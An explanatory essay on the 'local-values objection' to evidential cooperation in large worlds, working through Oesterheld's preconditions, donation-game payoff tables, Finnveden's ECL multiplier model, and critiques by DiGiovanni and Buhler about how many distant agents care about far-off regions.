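# The local-values objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

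## What evidential cooperation requires of its partners

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory and ethics about how people should treat the values of beings they will never meet. The universe is probably large enough to hold a great many civilisations that we can never contact, and some of their members probably think about decisions much as humans do. When two agents reason alike, the choice of one is evidence about the choice of the other. A person who gives up a little of what she values to help the values of distant agents therefore gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping hers.

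Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) was the first full treatment of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which it called multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published the paper. Some of the later work was also done there, but ECL is not one of the organisation's current priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

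Evidential cooperation works only between agents who care about what happens far away from them. The local-values objection is that most agents, whether evolved or built, may not.

### The donation game

Oesterheld explains the mechanism with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 coined the word "superrationality" for cooperation between agents who reason alike. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without communicating. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. The organiser explains in the letter that he or she picked the players because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. They play once, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

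| Her answer | All 19 others answer C | All 19 others answer D |
|---|---|---|
| C | $38 | $0 |
| D | $43 | $5 |

A player gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do. But if everyone answers D, each player gets $5, when they could all have had $38.

A causal reasoner considers only what her answer causes. Nothing she writes can change the other letters, so she answers D. An evidential reasoner considers what she should expect given her answer. If the other nineteen players are exact copies of her, they will answer as she does, so she expects $38 if she answers C and $5 if she answers D, and she answers C. Philosophers still disagree about who is right; *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for example, defends the causal answer for a prisoner's dilemma between two players who know little about how the other decides. The local-values objection does not depend on that dispute,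 because it concerns what the evidential reasoner stands to gain if she is right.

The players need not be copies of one another. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, use the term "acausal influence" for whatever makes an agent more likely to cooperate when a similar agent does. For an evidential reasoner, its size is the probability that another player cooperates given that she does, minus the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Suppose this difference, *q*, is the same for all nineteen others. Answering C instead of D costs her $5 and raises what she expects to receive from them by 38*q* dollars. She should cooperate whenever *q* is above 5/38, or about 0.13, so a fairly loose resemblance is enough.

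### From twenty players to a large universe

On Earth this reasoning seldom matters, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices supply. Nobody has such evidence about civilisations beyond the reach of any signal, and there may be very many of them. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies a vast number of agents, including one on which ordinary space is infinite. If one person's cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. She doesn't have to be sure that the multiverse exists. When Oesterheld discussed ECL on the podcast The Filan Cabinet (2025), the host introduced it as an idea for people who give a very large multiverse "at least some small probability".

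Oesterheld gives an example with two agents. The first cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. He can do 1 more unit of good by his own values, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who also value things like art, science and happy lives. The second agent cares mainly about art and whatever is interesting. Her world is full of interesting things, but it also contains a lot of suffering that she could easily relieve. If each works only for his or her own values, both miss a large gain. If they reason alike, the first agent's decision to be generous is evidence that the second is generous too.

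Oesterheld generalises from such cases and concludes that every cooperator should promote the same compromise utility function in her own region. This function is a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

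An agent can have reason to help someone who could never help her, if doing so gives her reason to expect help from someone else. In another of Oesterheld's games, six players sit in a circle, and each chooses between giving $5 to the next player and keeping $2. No player can give anything back to the player who gives to her. But if all six think alike, a player who gives has reason to expect that the player before her is giving too.

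In all these games, though, the reward is money that the recipient can spend, whereas distant civilisations exchange nothing. When the art lover relieves suffering in her world, the suffering reducer never learns of it or feels any effect. She benefits him only by making the universe as a whole fit his values better, and she does that only if his values extend to her part of it. If he wanted to end suffering only on his own planet, her help would be worth nothing to him.

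Treutlein's model shows where this assumption enters the mathematics. He treats each agent's utility as a sum of contributions from *n* players, each in a separate universe, and sorts the players into types by their values and circumstances. An agent of type *t* then has the expected utility

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′* | *t*) × *u*(*t′*, *t*)

Here *u*(*t′*, *t*) is the utility that a player of type *t′* produces for one of type *t*, *p*(*t′* | *t*) is the probability that an agent of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t′*, and the sum runs over all types. The first term covers what the agent does for herself in her own universe. When *n* is large, the second term is much larger than the first, which is why ECL could matter so much. But the second term counts only what others do in other universes. For an agent who is indifferent to those universes,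 every *u*(*t′*, *t*) in the sum is zero, and only the first term remains, however large *n* is.

### The five preconditions

Oesterheld saw this. He lists five conditions that an agent must meet to share in the gains, and calls all of them necessary:

1. She cares at least to some extent about states of the world, and not only about her own mental states or actions.
2. She cares about consequences in the parts of the multiverse where other cooperators may live.
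3. Other cooperators can work out her values in enough detail to act on them.
4. They have some power to serve those values.
5. Cooperation leaves everyone better off than they would be without it, which rules out pure zero-sum contests.

The second condition is that partners care about the multiverse. Oesterheld concedes that some agents who care about consequences will presumably care almost exclusively about their own part of it. Cooperation with these agents fails because it is "very difficult or impossible" to benefit them from anywhere else.

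Oesterheld suggests two things that might lead an agent to care only about what happens locally. The first is egoism. An agent who cares only about how her own life goes has no stake in events she will never experience. The second is what he calls absurdity heuristics, the habit of dismissing an idea because it sounds preposterous. Someone who finds talk of other universes ridiculous may give them no weight in her decisions, even if her stated principles treat near and distant events alike. In a footnote, Oesterheld considers whether this second case is really about values. A person might reject the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly branches, because it strikes her as absurd, and that seems to be a belief about physics. But he doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish disbelief from indifference in practice when the belief makes no testable prediction.

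Oesterheld finds no conclusive answer in the philosophical debate over whether distance in general matters morally. He infers from charitable giving that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near them.

An agent who has never heard of our part of the multiverse cannot help us, but Oesterheld denies that this makes her as useless a partner as an agent who does not care what happens here. As the circle game shows, others can still serve her values, and their doing so is evidence that they will receive help from agents they could never help.

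This is hard to reconcile with the footnote. If a sceptic about other universes is merely mistaken, her values may well extend to our region, so that help given here counts for her. But the same help is worth nothing to her if her scepticism is a way of not caring. Oesterheld says it may be impossible to tell which kind of sceptic she is.

Caring about distant places is also not quite enough. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, extraterrestrials who value only members of their own species and whose bodies could not exist under our physical laws. A Namuh might care about every other Namuh in the multiverse, but no one here could do anything for her. Oesterheld places this case under the fourth condition, the power to help, but it also helps explain the second. An agent has to care about what happens where other cooperators live, and about something those cooperators can change.

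An agent can meet the condition, and so be a partner, in some of her concerns but not in others. Most people want different things for their friends than for strangers on the other side of the world. Oesterheld calls these two parts of a person's values "near" and "far", and holds that only the far values matter for ECL.

### How later authors state the condition

Later writers have kept the requirement, usually stating it in a line or two. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (Center on Long-Term Risk, also 2017), Lukas Gloor called moral concern for the rest of the multiverse "one requirement" of the idea. Treutlein mentions that agents "may care about other universes as well" when he explains where gains from trade come from.

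In Nguyen and Aldred's explainer the assumption is easy to miss. They give three conditions under which ECL should change what someone does: very many agents have values different from hers, she can acausally influence them towards helping her values, and the benefit outweighs the cost. Caring about distant regions is not on the list. It appears in a footnote to their discussion of why the gains might be high: "Assuming agents care about what happens in other light cones at all." (An agent's light cone is, roughly, the region that her actions could ever affect.)

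The paper's worked example shows how much depends on that footnote. It involves a million agents, 10,000 of whom share one's values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what she values or $3 worth spread evenly over what everyone values. One's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if that agent shares one's values and by 0.001 if not. Defecting then produces about $21 worth of what one values, and cooperating about $30 worth. About $29.70 of that $30 comes from agents with different values. If these agents live beyond one's light cone, the $29.70 represents changes in places one will never see, which are a gain only to someone who cares about those places.

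Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL* (2023), gives the most exact version of this requirement. He assumes that his readers care about what happens outside their light cone, then defines a stronger condition, which he calls having universe-wide values. A person has such values if, on accepting that her actions acausally affected an enormous number of worlds quite unlike her own, she would say that most of the impact she cared about was on those worlds.

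The test is hypothetical, so a person can pass it while doubting that she has any such influence. She can also pass while caring much less about a distant stranger than about a neighbour, as long as her concern for strangers keeps growing with their number. Someone who would be mildly pleased to hear of one flourishing civilisation elsewhere, and no more pleased to hear of a billion of them, meets Oesterheld's condition as he words it but fails Finnveden's.

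Finnveden requires only some of a person's values to be universe-wide. Many people are unsure which moral view is right, or hold several at once, so he thinks it is probably more realistic to say that most humans' values have some universe-wide components. ECL then bears on what those components should bargain for within the person's overall outlook. He says he has not worked out whether such mixed values make it harder for someone to influence agents whose values are entirely universe-wide.

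Finnveden warns against confusing "universe-wide" values, which concern what happens anywhere, with "universalist" values, Oesterheld's term for values that a large fraction of cooperators share. Universalist values matter to ECL because an action that serves a widely shared concern, such as welfare or justice, does more for the compromise utility function than one that serves a single group's tribal loyalty. But how common a value is doesn't determine how far it reaches. An agent who wanted as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in existence, would have universe-wide values that hardly anyone shared. Nearly every civilisation might, on the other hand, value justice but care only about justice at home, and then none could do anything to serve another's concern for justice. Evidence that a value is widespread is therefore not by itself evidence that those who hold it would make good partners.

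The objection builds on what Oesterheld concedes. He accepts that an agent with purely local values, meaning values that nothing done outside her own region can satisfy, is no partner for ECL. He does not accept that such agents are the rule, or that ECL loses its practical force because of them. In full, the objection runs:

1. An agent gains from ECL only through what other agents do in regions far from her own.
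2. What they do there is a gain for her only if her values extend to those regions.
3. So an agent with only local values gains nothing from ECL. She has no reason of this kind to help others, and distant agents cannot help her.
4. Most of the evolved or artificial agents who might otherwise be partners have only local values, or values close to that.
5. ECL gives a person strong reason to change what she does only if many agents with values different from hers stand to gain from taking part.
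6. Therefore ECL gives her little reason to change what she does.

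## How local, egoistic and bounded values reduce the gains

An agent with purely local values cannot be a partner in this cooperation, however well she reasons about evidence. It is less clear whether ignorance of other worlds, selfishness or bounded values also rule an agent out.

### Indifference and ignorance

An agent who has never heard of other worlds can still gain from ECL, as the circle game suggested. To test this, Oesterheld imagines a multiverse in which different universes have different laws of physics. In a universe with complicated laws, the theory that many universes exist may be simpler than the theory that there is only one. The single-universe theory may be simpler where the laws are very simple, so the inhabitants may conclude that they are alone and cooperate with one another without considering anyone elsewhere.

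He believes the inhabitants of the complicated universes should still help them, because doing so is evidence that agents elsewhere will help too. He suspects something similar is true of our own multiverse. Some civilisations may discover neighbours the first time they look through a telescope, while others live where life looks much rarer than it is.

Indifference to part of the multiverse doesn't exclude an agent from cooperation either. Another of Oesterheld's characters, Luca, cares mainly about conscious experience and believes ordinary computation can never produce it. He thinks many universes are entirely computable, so their inhabitants feel nothing, although they reason about decisions much as he does. He doesn't care what happens there, and they can do nothing for him. But they may care about what happens in his universe, and he can serve their values with little effort. Oesterheld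 concludes that Luca should do so, because agents in the worlds Luca does care about are then more likely to serve his values. An agent with purely local values lacks this reason to cooperate because it doesn't care about any other worlds.

### Egoists

Selfish players can gain from cooperation in the donation game because the money reaches them. But nothing that distant civilisations do reaches an ordinary egoist, so an egoist gains nothing from their cooperation.

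*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes an altruist choosing between two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected her to take only Box B, and otherwise nothing. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because that saves one more life whatever is in Box B. An evidential reasoner takes only Box B, since she expects to save 9.9 lives that way and 1.1 by taking both. Taking both is therefore better by one life on the causal theory, while taking only Box B is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential theory.

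Suppose the chooser is 99% confident in the causal theory and weighs each theory's stakes by her confidence in it. Taking both boxes then wins by 0.99 to 0.088. But the universe probably contains many others who face similar choices. Her decision has no effect on them, so the causal stakes stay at one life, while the evidential stakes grow with every agent whose choice resembles hers. If her taking one box is evidence that each of the others is one percentage point more likely to do the same, about 1,025 of them are enough to make taking one box the better choice.

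MacAskill and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether people should hedge between decision theories. They also limit their conclusion to altruistic, morally motivated agents, and this limit is essential. If the boxes contain money and the chooser cares only about her own, the stakes remain 8.8 to 1 whether there are a thousand other choosers or a billion, because she gains nothing from the others' winnings. The altruism need not be impartial, though, as a footnote in the paper extends the argument to people who value distant goods less than near ones, provided that the discount isn't too steep.

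An egoist who regards distant copies of herself as herself is an exception. A civilisation that treats her copies well benefits her, however far away it is. Oesterheld discusses such agents only in an appendix on simulations, where he quotes a proposal by Paul Almond. A civilisation could simulate many worlds and treat their inhabitants kindly, perhaps even giving them an afterlife. Doing so would be evidence that similar civilisations do the same, and therefore that its own members live in a kindly run simulation and will have an afterlife. Egoists of this sort can cooperate across any distance, but only agents who can help their copies can benefit them.

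Values about one's own acts can reduce the gains in a similar way. A person who cares only that she herself never lies gains nothing from honesty elsewhere. Oesterheld doubts that many people's values are entirely like this, since most people who refuse to kill also want fewer murders, and that wish can extend to other worlds. He cites a 2014 survey of philosophers by Bourget and Chalmers. Only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44.1% favoured an ethics of rules or of character. Yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five.

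### Values with a ceiling

Bounded values, whose satisfaction has a ceiling, can either help or hurt cooperation. It depends on what the ceiling applies to.

Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. Each rules a universe with a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton lost to his or her own, so they gain nothing by cooperating. Suppose we change the case so that the queen values the paperclips in each universe at the square root of their tonnage, and the king values staples the same way. If each works alone, the queen gets √100 = 10 from her universe and nothing from the king's. If both divide their steel evenly between paperclips and staples, she gets √50 from each universe, or about 14.1 in total, and so does he. They gain from trade because returns diminish within each universe. The suffering reducer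 in Oesterheld's earlier example can gain in the same way, because little suffering is left in his own world.

The gain disappears if the square root applies to the total across both universes. The queen then gets √100 = 10 whether all 100 paperclips are in her universe or half are in the king's. ECL offers larger gains when an agent has nearly enough at home but still wants more elsewhere.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay on how hard it would be for humanity to reach a nearly ideal future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider the view that the value of the whole universe has a ceiling. The universe is so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. They argue that someone with this view should therefore, in practice, treat value as if it had no ceiling.

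Nearly linear values only partly preserve the gains from ECL. If an agent cares only about the universe's total, and more is always at least slightly better, she will still accept a small loss at home for a larger gain elsewhere, because the bound on her values shrinks both. But her values can be nearly linear and still barely rise with the total. If the universe already contains enough flourishing to bring her close to the upper bound, another billion happy worlds add almost nothing, and any separate concern for her family or her own planet can easily outweigh them. If she has reached the bound, distant help is worth nothing to her.

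The ceiling may instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Someone with this view cares about what happens within humanity's domain, however many other civilisations exist, so her values count as local for ECL. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views face major problems. One is that they can favour an option even when an alternative gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. That is a reason to give up the view on reflection, but it doesn't show that few agents hold it.

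A person's values can limit how much good things matter without limiting how much bad things matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count the two separately, and they consider any meaningful limit on bad things implausible. Near such a limit, a person could accept any amount of further suffering for a small amount of good. Someone with a limit only on good things might gain little from art or happiness in distant worlds but still gain a great deal from the relief of suffering there.

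Oesterheld notes that his prudential argument for acting as though the universe is large may fail for someone who wants to raise average welfare across the multiverse. His argument is that even at 50% odds that other civilisations exist, our decisions matter far more if they do, so we should plan mainly for that case. But someone who cares about the average may have much more influence on it if the universe is small.

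In a simple example of ECL, an agent who cooperates loses 1 unit of welfare at home. Each distant civilisation that cooperates produces 10 units of welfare, and her cooperating raises the probability that each one does so by 0.01. She gives equal odds to a universe with a billion other civilisations and a universe with only hers, and all civilisations have the same population. If she cares about total welfare, she expects to gain 50 million units and lose 1. If she cares about average welfare per civilisation, cooperating raises it by about 0.1 in the large universe and lowers it by 1 in the small one. This is an expected loss of about 0.45, so she should refuse. Adding another billion civilisations to the large universe would leave the gain there at about 0.1, so she should still refuse.

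A ceiling on the universe's total value can have a similar effect. A larger universe is probably closer to that ceiling, so what anyone does there makes less difference to the total.

### How many partners are enough

The donation game lets us calculate how much the gains shrink when many partners have only local values. Suppose the $2 gifts stand for good done in distant regions, so they are worthless to players with only local values. Suppose also that *m* of the other nineteen players have universe-wide values and the rest have only local ones. The local players gain nothing from anyone's cooperation, so they answer D whatever our player does. She can expect gifts only from the *m* others.

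If those *m* players always answer as she does, cooperating brings her 2*m* dollars and costs her 5, so she gains overall only if *m* is at least 3. The correlation may well be weaker. In one of Oesterheld's two-player examples, each player has an 80% chance of matching the other's choice, so cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates from 0.2 to 0.8. With those figures, our player's cooperation raises the amount she expects to receive by 0.6 × 2*m*, or 1.2*m* dollars, which exceeds her cost of 5 only if *m* is at least 5.

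| Others with universe-wide values (*m*) | Net gain from C, full correlation | Net gain from C, probability rising from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$1 | −$2.60 |
| 3 | $1 | −$1.40 |
| 4 | $3 | −$0.20 |
| 5 | $5 | $1 |
| 19 | $33 | $17.80 |

With the weaker correlation, the net gain from cooperating falls from $17.80 to $1 when fourteen of the nineteen other players have local values. Cooperation still pays, even though those fourteen are useless as partners.

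Cooperating pays because answering C adds $2 to every other player's account at once. Gifts to players with local values are wasted, but they don't reduce what anyone else receives, so only the number of suitable partners matters. If there were 1,900 other players and 19 of them had universe-wide values, full correlation would still bring a cooperator $38.

Now suppose that each cooperator has a fixed $38 to divide equally among all the others. With 1,900 others, each receives two cents. The 19 suitable partners together send our player 38 cents, far less than the $5 she gave up. With help divided this way, she gains only if the share of other players who have universe-wide values is above 13% with full correlation, or above 22% with the weaker one, however many players there are. This assumes that cooperators cannot tell which accounts to skip.

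Real cooperation probably includes both help that any number of value systems can share and help that must be divided among them. Making a society more just serves everyone, anywhere, who wants justice there, and an additional beneficiary doesn't reduce the benefit to the rest. But time spent working out what an unfamiliar value system requires can't be spent on the others. Lukas Gloor stresses this second kind of help in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). He argues that each value system that joins the compromise leaves a smaller share of every participant's attention for the rest. In his view, the gains come from priorities that several value systems share and from each participant doing what she is best placed to do, not from the number of participants. He therefore rejects the argument that ECL deserves great weight simply because, if it works, our decisions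 have a vastly wider reach.

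## The reply that agents with only local values drop out of the calculation

According to the objection, the large number of agents who may have only local values counts against ECL. One reply is that we can leave these agents out when we compare our options, because they will not cooperate whatever we do, so our choice gives us no evidence about theirs.

Oesterheld makes an early version of this point by considering *n* agents whose decisions correlate perfectly and whose goals do not overlap. Each can either produce *u* units of value for herself or give *w* units to each of *k* randomly chosen members of the group. If one of them helps, all of them do. Each helper has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given member, so a member who helps can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *w* = *kw* units in return. She should help whenever *kw* is greater than *u*, regardless of the size of the group or the number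 of defectors outside it.

In this example, though, help goes only to members of the group, and Oesterheld assumes that all of them can benefit from what happens in other universes. The calculation doesn't cover help that also goes to agents who can't benefit in this way.

### Finnveden's model

Finnveden's model in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* allows for weaker correlations and partly overlapping values. He wanted to know how much more ECL should make us care about getting a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) to treat distant civilisations well, but the model applies to any choice between helping others broadly and serving our own values.

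There are *N* distant civilisations, where *N* is large. We can either benefit our own universe-wide values by *x* units, where *x* is less than 1, or benefit the values of one randomly chosen civilisation by 1 unit. Two numbers describe each civilisation *i*:

- *v*(*i*) is its value overlap with us, meaning how much we care about a benefit to its values as a fraction of how much we care about the same benefit to our own.
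- *c*(*i*) is our acausal influence on it. With this probability, civilisation *i* takes the action analogous to ours; otherwise it decides independently of us.

Let *f* be the average of *v*(*i*) over all civilisations. Without ECL, we care about benefits to a random civilisation only because its values overlap with ours. A unit of benefit to it is worth *f* units to us, so we should help only if *f* is greater than *x*.

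With ECL, we also consider what our choice tells us about the others. If we benefit our own values, each civilisation is more likely, by *c*(*i*), to benefit its own values by *x* units, which is worth *x* × *v*(*i*) to us. If we help a random civilisation, each of the others is more likely, by *c*(*i*), to help a random civilisation too. That is worth *f* to us, whoever does the helping. The totals are:

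Benefiting our own values: *x* × Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*)

Helping a random civilisation: *f* × Σ *c*(*i*)

Our own action adds one more term to each total, which is negligible when *N* is large. Helping is better if *x* is less than *f* × Σ *c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*). ECL therefore multiplies the worth of helping by

Σ *c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*)

The numerator of this fraction is all of our acausal influence. The denominator is the same influence weighted by how far each civilisation shares our values, so the multiplier is large if most of the civilisations we influence want different things from us.

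To put numbers on it, Finnveden defines two averages. The first, *a*, is our average influence weighted by value overlap: Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ *v*(*i*). The second, *b*, is our average influence weighted by the lack of overlap: Σ *c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ (1 − *v*(*i*)). Since the overlaps sum to *Nf* and the gaps to *N*(1 − *f*), the multiplier becomes

1 + ((1 − *f*) / *f*) × (*b* / *a*)

Multiplying this by *f* gives the worth of a unit of help once we take ECL into account:

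*f* + (1 − *f*) × (*b* / *a*)

We would care about the first term anyway, and ECL adds the second. ECL gives someone who already cares a lot about alien values little reason to change her mind, but it may give someone who hardly cares about them reason to care many times more.

Finnveden calls his inputs "pretty wild guesses". He sees a one-in-three chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonism, and supposes that a third of evolved civilisations' universe-wide values would then match his. Otherwise he expects to end up with complex values and to care about benefits to evolved aliens about 10% as much as benefits to his own values. So *f* is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.18. He also guesses that we correlate a third as much with civilisations that don't share our values as with those that do, so *b*/*a* is 1/3. The multiplier is then about 2.5, which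 raises the value of a unit of help from about 0.18 to about 0.45.

Finnveden suspects that if he thought about it for longer, he would put the multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10. The top of that range requires a lower *f* than his guess of 0.18, which gives a multiplier of only 5.6 even if we correlate equally with everyone. If *b*/*a* is one third, *f* would have to be about 0.04 for the multiplier to reach 10.

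The model also assumes that other civilisations face much the same trade-off as we do, with a similar *x*. Finnveden finds this "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first attempt. He is reassured because civilisations whose choices are not analogous to ours do not affect the multiplier.

### Partners and recipients

We are thinking about ECL because we want to benefit our universe-wide values. Civilisations with only local values have no analogous reason to think about it, so Finnveden concludes that our influence on them is probably zero. They therefore add nothing to either sum, and the multiplier would still be 2.5 if nine civilisations in ten had only local values.

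Setting *c*(*i*) to zero for agents with only local values doesn't bias the result in favour of ECL. If some of them correlated with us and we cared nothing for their values, they would raise the multiplier by increasing the numerator and leaving the denominator unchanged.

However, we have to leave them out consistently. Suppose someone counts them when calculating *f*, which lowers it from 0.18 to 0.018, but keeps *b*/*a* at one third. She gets a multiplier of about 19, as if ECL mattered more the fewer partners there were. She should also have used a much smaller *b*, because it must now include all the civilisations she cannot influence. With the correct *b*, the multiplier is 2.5 again.

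So local values do not weaken the multiplier. But a civilisation that drops out as a partner may still receive help. Finnveden does not work out this case, though his formulas extend easily to it. Suppose that only a share *q* of possible recipients have universe-wide values, that nobody can tell which ones, and that help given to the rest is worth nothing to us. Helping a random civilisation is then worth *qf* to us instead of *f*, whether the help comes from us or from anyone else. The multiplier stays the same, because *q* reduces the worth of helping by the same factor with and without ECL. But with ECL, the worth of a unit of help falls from 0.45 to 0.45*q*, which is 0.045 if *q* is 0.1.

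This greatly affects what we should do. Suppose the same effort could instead benefit our own values by 0.3 units. When *q* is 1, a unit of help is worth less than 0.3 without ECL and more than 0.3 with it, so ECL changes the right choice. When *q* is 0.1, the help is worth 0.018 without ECL and 0.045 with it, so we should serve our own values either way. ECL can then change our choice only if the benefit to our own values, *x*, lies between those two figures, a range one tenth as wide as when *q* is 1.

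Aimed help avoids this loss. If we could direct every unit to a civilisation with universe-wide values, each unit would again be worth 0.45, however rare such civilisations were. Aiming may not be very hard if we can never interact with the civilisation. All we can do for it is change our own region to suit its values, and a civilisation with only local values has no preferences about our region. We waste effort only if we mistake a local concern for a far-reaching one, for example by assuming that every species that protects its own young also wants young creatures protected elsewhere. Finnveden expects future actors to know far more than we do about which values exist, so they should make fewer such mistakes.

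Finnveden's interventions also cover civilisations that we or our machines might physically meet, and help is harder to target there. An AI that treats its neighbours in space well will benefit them whether or not they care about distant regions. But this help may not be wasted, because we might be glad that a civilisation flourishes even if it cares only about itself. If we valued benefits to civilisations with only local values as much as benefits to others, a unit of untargeted help would still be worth 0.45, so 0.45*q* is the worst case.

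### Agents whose values are partly local

Most agents probably have a mix of universe-wide and local values, though the argument so far has treated each civilisation as having only one kind. Oesterheld argues that people with mixed concerns can gain by moving resources towards the concerns they share. He imagines a group who all care about justice, welfare and freedom, while each member also cares about things that matter to few of the others, such as her own interests or her tribe. If everyone spends less on the private concerns and more on the shared ones, each member loses a little on her private concerns but benefits from what all the others do for justice, welfare and freedom.

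Oesterheld adds that the case is "not entirely clear", because it treats a person's values as a simple weighted sum, and people may not be like that. He suggests that most people probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold, and someone below that threshold would refuse the exchange. Anyone who cares only about private concerns would lose from the exchange. The line between private and shared concerns can also be unclear, since many people want other groups' traditions preserved, although he thinks this wish is usually weak.

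Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) extends the idea to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. She values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. But if everyone chooses happy civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of them instead of one galaxy of her own simulations, and is a thousand times better off.

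On Earth, people would need an agreement or a tax for this, because each would prefer to let the others pay. ECL requires neither, because an agent who keeps her galaxy for herself has evidence that similar agents are doing the same. Her gain from choosing the shared good depends on the ratio of correlated agents who value that good to those who share her private value. If her private value is pure self-interest, no distant agent shares it, and the ratio can be enormous. So even a very selfish agent might make a good partner if she places some small value on what happens across the universe, and that value keeps growing with the amount of good done there.

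She also has to respond to the better bargain, and many people may not. Forethought points out that people who learn how much good certain charities do per dollar very rarely change how they divide their money between themselves and others. ECL won't persuade someone to spend more on shared goods if she always spends the same fraction on them, whatever they cost. Finnveden similarly feels that learning how large the future could be has already made him about as altruistic as such abstract arguments can, so ECL has little room to make him less selfish.

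Finnveden's advice about mixed values implies that ECL could still affect how someone with such values spends the altruistic fraction of her resources. If she always devotes a tenth of her resources to far-reaching concerns, she can still cooperate, but only with that tenth.

### Correlation with agents who want different things

All these gains require us to correlate with agents whose values differ from ours. Forethought's authors disagree about how closely an agent's values are linked to how it makes decisions, and so about how large the gains are. In Finnveden's model, this is a disagreement about *b*/*a*. The table uses his estimate of *f* and shows what other values of *b*/*a* would imply, both when all recipients have universe-wide values and when only a tenth do. It assumes that help is untargeted and that helping the other recipients is worth nothing to us.

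| *b*/*a* | Multiplier | Worth of a unit of help (*q* = 1) | Worth of a unit of help (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 1/10 | 1.46 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 1/30 | 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.021 |

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) gives a reason to expect a low ratio. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. If the ratio were one in thirty, ECL would make helping others only about 15% more valuable, even if every civilisation had universe-wide values. DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, later wrote that his argument "basically holds up", although he thinks other topics matter more.

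Jim Buhler reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 critique. He accepts ECL in theory but doubts that it should change what any human does. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, which he thinks is very rare. A person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or on who presents it, so her decisions on two different days may not be linked. When two agents do resemble each other this closely, he expects the usual reason to be a common origin, as with related animals that look alike. Agents who share an origin with a person would probably share her values too. She could hardly predict the values of any other agents whose decisions were linked to hers, so trying to help them would be more likely to waste her effort than to benefit her.

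Buhler later published the piece with a warning that it may not reflect his current views, and said that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. His argument that correlation is fragile is weaker than it seems. If a change of mood can break the link between a person and herself on another day, it also weakens her link to agents who share her values. That lowers both *a* and *b*, and the multiplier depends only on their ratio. Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing, for simplicity, whereas ECL can work with slight changes in probability across many agents. The claim about common origins is more damaging because it gives a reason why *b* should be lower than *a*. His point about unpredictable values instead resembles a low *q*, because much of the help would go to values that no partner holds.

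Buhler allows that the gains might still be large if an enormous number of agents correlate with us. That may be true in absolute terms, but in Finnveden's model, adding more civilisations of every kind also increases what we gain by serving our own values, so it doesn't make helping others a better choice.

Finnveden considers the same question for people who mainly want to bring about good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. The argument for ECL is almost the same for both groups, which suggests that a member's choice is equally good evidence about each. But she already has evidence about how people in general respond to such arguments, so her own choice may mostly be evidence about people who are especially like her, and they may well share her values. Finnveden concludes that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about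 people who share his.

That guess is about humans, and he thinks ECL gives us less reason to care about alien values than about other humans' values. If the ratio for aliens were also one in ten, the multiplier would be 1.46, just below his range.

Oesterheld has given a more optimistic estimate in conversation. He would be indifferent between a case where everyone in a decision situation like his acts on ECL, whatever their values, and a case where none of them do but those who share his values have 1.5 to 5 times the resources. This range overlaps with Finnveden's, but it measures the total value of acting on ECL rather than the value of one kind of help. It therefore doesn't show whether he made any deduction for help that goes to agents with only local values.

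## How common universe-wide values are among humans, evolved aliens and AIs

Whether most possible partners have only local values is a factual question, but nobody can survey them. The relevant quantity is the share of agents who care about regions they can never reach, weighted by how much each agent can do. The weighting matters because a civilisation that settles a thousand galaxies can do far more for the values of distant agents than one that never leaves its planet. Oesterheld would therefore give less weight to the values of civilisations that destroy themselves early or choose not to settle space.

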